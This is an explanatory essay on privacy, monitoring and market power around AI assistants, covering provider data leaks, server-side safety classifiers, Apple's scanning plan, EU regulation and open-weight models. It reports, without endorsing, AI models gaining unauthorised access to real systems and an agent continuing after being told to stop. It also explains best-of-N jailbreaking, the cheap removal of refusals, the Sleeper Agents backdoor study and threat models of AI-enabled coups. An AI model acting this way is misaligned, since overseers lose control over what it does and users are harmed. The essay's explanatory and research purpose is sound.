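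Other leaks happened without a break-in. A request can pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each can read all of it. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting binds only the first company. On one open marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to use them to log in to a remote server.

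A Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Someone had evidently stored the link, though this doesn't prove the lab had stored the whole prompt. On 24 November the Chinese company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and opened some of them automatically. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, MiniMax has switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the stored links.

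OpenRouter, the marketplace that dropped Phala, removed three providers in all. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

These tests detect a theft only if the thief uses the stolen keys. Someone who copied the prompts and ignored the keys would have left no trace, so three breaches is a minimum. Reading a stolen message about a possible pregnancy doesn't trigger an alert at Amazon, and the person who wrote it may never learn that anyone has read it. Most of the evidence concerns resellers and smaller hosts, and the largest companies may not leak at the same rate.

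### What companies catch by looking

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. A single request to draft an article looks harmless, and the pattern appears only to someone who can connect many requests and accounts. OpenAI's report covers the campaigns it caught, so it can't show how many the company missed.

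A company that runs the model can also intervene during a conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise risky requests. If a classifier flags a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's servers can pass the question to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, though many of the users affected presumably have legitimate questions. Users can't remove or skip the classifier, because it runs on Anthropic's servers along with both models.

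Checking each request separately misses some attacks, which is Anthropic's main reason for storing them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Anyone who can see all 500 together will spot the attack immediately. A stored record also helps reveal a thief using a customer's stolen password, because the thief's requests will look different from the customer's usual ones.

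The developer of a downloaded model can't see how people use it. If the model later proves to be good at something dangerous, the developer can stop offering it but can't retrieve the copies. Built-in refusals don't help much because users can remove them, as researchers did in 2023 with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

### Checks that keep conversations away from the company

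Between full logs and no oversight, there are designs in which software examines the conversation and the company learns little or nothing about it.

A phone can check the prompt with one small classifier before it reaches the model and check the reply with another before it reaches the user. If either classifier flags the text, the phone shows a refusal and sends nothing to anyone. Apple's on-device model comes with filters of this kind. These filters check one exchange at a time, and an attacker can keep trying variations without losing an account. Someone who runs an open-weight model can delete the filter. Whoever writes the phone's updates can add subjects to the filter, and the owner has no easy way to find out which subjects it covers.

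**A classifier inside a protected server.** The steps are the same, but the user can't remove the filter, and a change to it should appear in the public log if the hardware measures the filter's settings as well as the program. Trail of Bits found gaps in what Meta's system measured. Apple can't build a profile of the woman because the server forgets each request and doesn't know who sent it, but this also prevents Apple from linking 500 variations of a prompt and recognising a persistent attacker.

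**Statistics that hide individuals.** Suppose a phone maker wants to know how often its filter fires. Each phone reports a yes or a no, but gives the true answer only three times in four and the opposite answer otherwise. If a share *s* of phones had the filter fire, then

share answering yes = 0.25 + 0.5 × *s*

If 260,000 of a million phones answer yes, the filter has fired on about 2% of them (*s*), give or take 0.2 points. A yes from one phone proves little, because a quarter of the phones with nothing to report also answer yes. The differential privacy parameter, epsilon, is 1.1. But if the filter fired on only 100 of the million phones, they would add about 50 yes answers, while chance alone moves the total by more than 400. The method therefore works for common behaviour but not for rare, dangerous behaviour. The company also chooses the questions, and asking the same phone ten of them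 can raise epsilon to 11, which leaves very little privacy protection.

Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, produces statistics from ordinary conversation logs. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of only the larger groups. Leaving out small groups protects the privacy of a few people with an unusual illness, but it would also hide a few people with an unusual weapon.

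Some monitoring systems limit what the provider learns when an automated check flags activity. OpenAI previewed one, Private Safety Processing, in August. Conversations stay on infrastructure the business customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation in an appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, EFS, that analyses a rolling window of stored traffic and sends its flags to the customer's own staff.

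Most flags will be wrong, so it matters who reads the flagged conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of 100 million conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. Under both designs, people working for the customer review the flagged conversations, which the customer already had the right to see.

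This arrangement is weakest when the customer is the attacker. If the sham research centre in Latin America had bought such a service, the detailed alert would have gone to the people running the campaign. OpenAI would at least have learned the alert's category and could have closed the account, but it couldn't have read the conversations to check that the alert was right. The provider also decides which categories exist, and could create one for questions about abortion as easily as one for hacking. Customers can see the alerts they receive, so they might notice a new category and object. Consumers have no security team to do this for them, and neither company has offered them this arrangement.

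### Scanning on phones

Apple's plan of August 2021 to find images of child sexual abuse is the best-documented attempt to put limited disclosure on ordinary people's devices. It had four steps:

1. Before a photo went to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone computed a fingerprint designed to survive resizing and small edits.
2. The phone compared this with a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Neither the phone nor its owner learned whether there was a match.
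3. The phone attached an encrypted voucher to the photo. Each matching photo's voucher also contained one share of a key.
4. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple would have enough shares to rebuild the key, open those vouchers and have its staff look at small copies of the photos.

A simple line shows how the key-sharing works. If the threshold is two matches and the secret key is 7, the key can be hidden as the height at which the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* meets the vertical axis. The first match gives Apple the point (1, 11), which reveals nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through it. The second gives (2, 15), which fixes the line and therefore the key. A threshold of 30 uses a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine.

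The 30-match threshold was a good defence against accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, about 1% of people with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match, but practically nobody would have 30. The threshold was weaker against deliberate attacks. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made harmless pictures with the same fingerprint as another image. An attacker who obtained fingerprints from the real list could have sent a victim pictures made to match them. The system would also have missed images not yet on the list, and anyone who turned off iCloud photo storage.

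The larger dispute was over whether the searches could be expanded. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers argued that once phones search private files, a government can demand that they search for something else. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. The two-country rule was useful, but a new law could have forced Apple to drop it. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

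Supporters of scanning also point out that the children in these images are real, that the pictures keep circulating, and that end-to-end encryption stops companies from finding them the way they used to. The European Commission made a similar argument in 2022 when it proposed a law that could have required messaging services to scan. In November 2025, EU governments agreed on a position that dropped compulsory scanning but allowed companies to scan voluntarily.

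Language models make the problem of scope worse. Apple's system could find only pictures on a list, and someone had to add each new one. A classifier built on a language model can search for anything described in a sentence. Where abortion is a crime, changing "messages planning a bombing" to "messages planning to end a pregnancy" would make a safety filter on a woman's phone report her to the authorities, with no other change to the phone or the filter.

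### Capable models and ordinary ones

The argument for central monitoring is that some models could do great damage if misused. A company that hosts such a model can notice an attack spread over weeks, close the account and repair its filters the same night. For most customers, the drawback is a record that a few reviewers might open within 30 days. The company may also need to monitor the model itself. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop, which checks of single messages can miss.

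Opponents of monitoring can argue that serious attackers will be the first to leave monitored services. An open-weight model has already turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, and nobody could monitor its users. Monitoring then mostly records people who have nothing to hide from the police but want to keep information from a partner, an employer or a thief. Moore's tests show that thieves reach hosting companies. People also ask fewer questions when they expect someone to read them, and the loss is greatest for those with an embarrassing symptom or a legal problem.

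The argument for monitoring is strongest for a model that can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do yet. If a downloadable model can do the same thing, an attacker can use it to avoid monitoring, and open-weight models gain each new capability some months later. Keeping records of a given model's use should therefore become harder to justify as the model ages. The records still have some value, because many offenders don't bother to switch. The Russian and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, although open-weight models could have written their articles.

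Capability is therefore a better basis for the rule than location. A model that only summarises messages is of almost no use to an attacker, whether it runs on a phone or a server, so it doesn't need a log for this purpose in either place. Anthropic's June policy is partly based on capability. It applies to the company's most capable models on every cloud platform that offers them, and leaves business customers' terms for its weaker models unchanged. But it also covers every harmless conversation with a capable model, including a doctor's question about a patient. Storing only conversations about hacking or biology would leave out the doctor's question but miss attackers who disguise their topic.

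A company can tighten or relax its monitoring of a model on its servers as evidence comes in, but its only real decision about a downloadable model comes before release.

### What regulators can inspect

European privacy regulators have strong powers where records exist. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can demand any personal data and information they need from a company and enter its premises. The EU's AI Act adds powers over the models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding documents and running its own tests, if necessary with access to the source code.

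| Arrangement | Privacy regulators, under the GDPR | The Commission, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | Stored conversations, staff procedures and contracts with reviewers | The developer's documents and the model |
| Protected cloud | Software, risk assessments and hardware procedures, but no past requests | The developer's documents and the model |
| Closed model on a phone | The maker's software and whatever the phone sends back | The developer's documents and the model |
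| Open-weight model on the user's computer | The developer's handling of training data, but not the user's private use | The developer's documents, with fewer duties for most free and open models |

The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, so it doesn't cover a woman who runs her own model on her messages, even though they include messages from her sister. If a phone runs a closed model, a regulator can reverse-engineer the software but has no record of what the model told users, so the regulator has to test it with invented users.

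The AI Act also has a logging rule that is in tension with zero retention. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. EU lawmakers agreed this year to delay the duties for most such systems until December 2027. An assistant that plans a week and guesses at a pregnancy probably isn't high-risk, so the rule wouldn't require anyone to log its guesses.

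The Act's duties for the most capable models apply wherever the model runs. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, and the exemptions for free and open models no longer apply. But the developer of a downloadable model can report only the incidents it hears about.

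## Whether local models spread power

When the model runs on the woman's phone, no cloud company processes her question. She still depends on the companies that made the chip, trained the model, wrote the operating system and run the app store, and only a few companies do each of these things.

| Layer | Main companies | Apple's supplier for Siri AI | Needed when the phone answers |
|---|---|---|---|
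| Factories for advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | TSMC | Yes |
| AI chips for data centres | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Google for training, Nvidia for running the largest model | No, but training the phone's model required them |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Apple itself and Google | No |
| Trained weights | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies | Apple, working with Google | Yes |
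| Operating system | Apple and Google | Apple | Yes |
| App store | Apple and Google | Apple | Yes, for other companies' apps |
| Personal data | Whoever runs her phone, email and messaging | Apple, plus the apps she connects | Yes |

The best figures cover the layers that regulators have investigated. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that 90–100% of British mobile devices ran on Apple's or Google's platform. It also found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. In the EU, around 60% of mobile users have Android, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and almost everyone else has an iPhone. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Market shares for trained weights are harder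 to measure, because a downloaded model leaves no record of how much anyone uses it.

A large market share gives a company different powers at different layers. Nvidia could raise its prices or refuse to sell to a country, but it cannot change which clinic the woman's assistant suggests. Apple can change that with an update, but only on its own devices.

### What Apple gets from Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini technology. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, puts the price at about $1 billion a year and up to $5 billion in total. Those figures come from press reports, and the companies have disclosed few of the contract's terms.

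Apple trained all five of its new models from a shared starting point on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and then adapted each one to its job. Even the smaller phone model, which has 3 billion parameters and can answer without contacting a server, therefore depended on Google's hardware and expertise. Four of the five models run on Apple's own chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the largest, with 1.2 trillion parameters, runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres.

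If Google ended the arrangement, the models already on people's phones would keep running, because they need nothing from Google to produce an answer. Apple would have to host the largest model elsewhere, which it could probably do, since other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia GPUs. Replacing Google for the next generation of models would be harder. Apple would need a new partner or would have to train models of the same quality alone, which it has just chosen not to do despite being one of the richest companies in the world. Apple may therefore still need Google for each major improvement, even though running models on the phone means it doesn't need Google for each request.

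Apple's $1 billion fee makes it hard to judge which company depends more on the other. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search traffic, and Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, points out that Google could raise that payment enough to cancel out the fee. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through its payments to Apple. Scott Morton fears that the Gemini deal could close the iPhone to rival AI companies in the same way, and she wants a separate investigation. The risk is plausible, but nobody has shown that the contract is exclusive. Apple still offers ChatGPT, and its engineers have prepared to add Claude.

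### The operating system as a gate

According to Scott Morton, an assistant needs four things from a phone: a way for the user to summon it, access to the data in her apps, the ability to act inside those apps, and use of the phone's processor. The operating system controls all four. On Android, only the default assistant can use AppSearch, an index for searching data from many apps at once, and only one app can be the default.

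A user can install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, but it can't do most of what makes an assistant useful. An open-weight model running on the woman's phone, for example, would have no easy way to read her messages or calendar. On a laptop she can give a program access to her files herself, so open-weight models have so far given people more control on laptops than on phones.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses this problem by regulating companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers because so many people and businesses have to go through them. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system's features as its own services have, free of charge. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

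On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to apply this rule to AI on Android. The decision covers 11 features. A rival assistant will be able to respond to its own spoken wake word, search the data that apps store on the phone, send a message or add a calendar entry, and operate other apps in a hidden window while the user does something else. Google must also open Gmail, Calendar and Maps to these assistants. Most of the changes are due by August 2027, about seven months later than the Commission proposed in April.

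Two of the features matter most for local models. Rival assistants must get the same performance from Gemini Nano as Google's own services. They must also be able to install their own on-device models and run them in the background on equal terms. An assistant that reads every message locally would be of little use if Android kept shutting it down to save power while leaving Gemini running. However, the decision only requires what a phone's hardware can already do, so a cheap phone with little memory will still need the cloud.

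Wider access lets more companies see intimate data. If the woman switches to an assistant whose model runs on an ordinary cloud server, she may send that server messages that Gemini would have processed on her phone. Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions risks a security catastrophe. Google has an interest in saying so, but hidden instructions in messages are a real danger for any assistant, including Gemini.

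The Commission addresses this through user consent and certification. For five sensitive features, including the ones that read app data and operate apps, Google may limit access to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent assessors will certify the assistants. Each assessment may take at most four weeks, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this scheme for giving Google back some of the discretion that the April draft had removed. The deadlines limit how far Google can abuse that discretion, but a volunteer project offering a free local assistant may find certification much harder than OpenAI would. The user's consent also doesn't cover messages other people sent her.

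The DMA also covers personal data. Users can give another company continuous, real-time access to the data they have generated on a gatekeeper's platform, which goes further than the GDPR's right to a copy. Google's tool for search history, for example, lets a user authorise access for up to 180 days at a time. From January 2027 Google must also share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Sharing this data could weaken one of Google's largest advantages, but it also gives more companies people's searches about their health, so users' privacy depends on how well the data is anonymised.

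### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Apple unveiled Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that it would not release it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Europeans can use it on Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset because the Commission has not designated those systems under the DMA.

Apple blames the DMA, saying regulators would make it give any AI assistant nearly unlimited access to the phone as soon as Siri AI launched, including the power to read and send messages and make purchases. Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It offered to introduce the agent over 18 months, with Siri AI available in the meantime, but the Commission refused.

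The European Commission calls Apple's explanation incorrect. According to its *EU Citizens Q&A*, nothing in the DMA prohibits Siri AI, and Apple alone decided to withhold it. The law requires only that Apple give others equivalent features, with the user's consent. The Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply and asked for an exemption of more than 18 months, which would be illegal and could entrench Apple in a new market. A Commission spokesman said the exemption was "not an option," according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

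Both sides seem to be describing the same offer. Apple wanted to launch first and open up gradually, and the Commission considers that interim period an exemption. So the DMA did prevent the launch Apple wanted, and Apple chose not to launch rather than give equal access from the first day.

Apple's security concern is reasonable, since each additional assistant gives attackers another target. But Siri AI has the same weakness, and Mac users can already give rival programs broad access to their computers. Scott Morton thinks the privacy argument fails, partly because Apple has already let Google provide AI services to iPhone users. That point is weak, because although Google helped build the model, Apple designed its servers so that Google can't read the requests. She argues more convincingly that Apple could set standards that rivals must meet, as the Commission later allowed Google to do.

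The Android decision also makes the Commission's refusal look less clear-cut. Google has just over a year to open most of the features, and Gemini keeps its privileged access in the meantime. Apple asked for 18 months. The main difference is that Gemini was already on European phones, so the Commission could only set a date for ending its advantage. It could stop Siri AI from gaining one in the first place.

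Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but it was still unresolved in early October. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that European iPhones will not get the assistant before 2027 and that Apple has deliberately used its absence to pressure Brussels. Markeviciute (2026) asks what measurable benefit the DMA has brought consumers. For AI assistants there is little so far, since European iPhone owners have lost a feature and Android owners will have to wait until 2027 for theirs.

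### Protection from companies and governments

Supporters of open models argue that these models stop a few companies from controlling AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), where he also complained about Apple's limits on what Meta can build for iPhones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more worried about governments. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he warned that AI could make it much easier for a small group to watch and control everyone else, and he favoured technologies that protect people without a central authority.

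The argument that local models spread power is strongest on surveillance. If millions of people run assistants on their own devices, there is no single store of conversations that a court could order preserved or a thief could copy. Anyone who wants the messages has to get into one device at a time, which is possible for a few targets but very difficult for a whole population. The protection is weaker on phones if the maker can change the software on every device at once.

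Running a model locally gives people less protection from manipulation, because the model reflects its developer's choices wherever it runs. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center had a political interest in that result, but anyone can repeat the test on downloaded weights. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

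### Dangerous abilities and exclusive ones

Opponents of wide release reply that it also gives power to people who will abuse it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models may soon be too dangerous to release. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) countered in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be judged by the risk they add to that of tools people already have, and that for most kinds of misuse the evidence was too thin to judge.

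Evidence on hacking has since become stronger. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox went beyond what a search engine could do. This is a reason against releasing some models, but it hardly applies to small ones that sort messages on a phone.

Keeping strong models in a few hands creates a different danger, that someone could use them to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. They are most concerned about AI systems that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and capabilities that only a small group can use. That last risk grows if companies withhold every capable model. They suggest that developers share strong capabilities with several independent groups, which would reduce the risk without putting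 the weights on the internet.

Phone assistants raise a smaller version of the same problem. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult could slightly favour one candidate in its news summaries. If one company supplies the model, running it on each person's phone does not reduce this risk. Having models from different developers would help, even if they all ran in the cloud.

### Concentrated training

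Some critics think debates about whether models are open and where they run miss the main source of power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that releasing a model leaves computing power, data and development tools with the same few companies. Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, also cares where data goes.

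Apple's recent experience supports them. It has its own chips, its own data centres and enormous wealth, but it still built its models with Google. A start-up with none of these is in a far weaker position. American companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups and European ones 6%, according to figures Scott Morton takes from the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness. She hopes guaranteed access to phones will draw AI companies to Europe. But the DMA gives the same access to an American company with European users, so it offers founders little reason to move.

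China's open-weight developers are the best evidence that local models spread power. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, cost $5.6 million. The full cost, including salaries and earlier experiments, was much higher, but a company far smaller than Google could still afford it. Once DeepSeek released the weights, any hosting company could sell the model, and users could switch between hosts without changing models. The power to set prices and terms can therefore spread even if only a few companies train models.

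Power may also have moved to another small group of companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese developers had about 17% of recent downloads, narrowly more than American developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were so prominent that the researchers saw a possible new consolidation of market power. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the maker of GLM. Europeans who run these models at home depend less on American companies for their next model and more on companies that answer to the Chinese government.

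### Whether people would switch

Wider choice spreads power only if enough people act on it. The Commission points out that use of the Firefox browser on iPhones in France and Germany roughly doubled after the DMA forced Apple to show people a list of browsers. But if only 2% of iPhone users there had used Firefox before, only about another 2% would have switched.

The best experimental evidence comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American users of Google to actively choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it afterwards. They also changed some people's default to Bing, and many never changed it back. So a choice screen does little by itself, and people learn how good an alternative is mainly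 by using it.

Defaults could matter more or less for assistants than for search engines. ChatGPT won its users without being the default on any major phone, which shows that people will seek out a product that is clearly better. But people can switch search engines without losing anything, while a new assistant would lack two years of the woman's history. Phone makers also reserve the deepest access for their own assistants, so an ordinary trial would not show her what a rival could do with the same permissions. The Android decision will make a fair comparison possible in 2027.

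### If companies stop releasing weights

Open-weight models exist because companies choose to publish them, and many companies hold back their best. OpenAI released GPT-OSS but kept GPT-5 closed, and Google gives away Gemma but sells access to Gemini. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models but not the largest, Qwen3-Max. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were the way forward, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

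If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the copies on people's computers would keep working, and common licences such as Apache 2.0 can't be withdrawn. Five years later, the woman's model could still find a mention of nausea in a message. But it wouldn't know about new medicines unless she connected it to current information, and fraudsters would be using newer models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Without new releases, that gap would reach 16 months after a year and keep growing.

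People who never run a local model would lose out too. As the open models aged, closed providers would face less competition from them and could more easily raise prices, add advertising or store conversations for longer.

Governments could train replacements. In 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions, and documented its training data and methods. It was well behind the best open-weight models of the time, and the supercomputer that trained it uses Nvidia chips. But a private assistant for messages and appointments doesn't need the best model, and a public developer has no advertising or phone business to protect.
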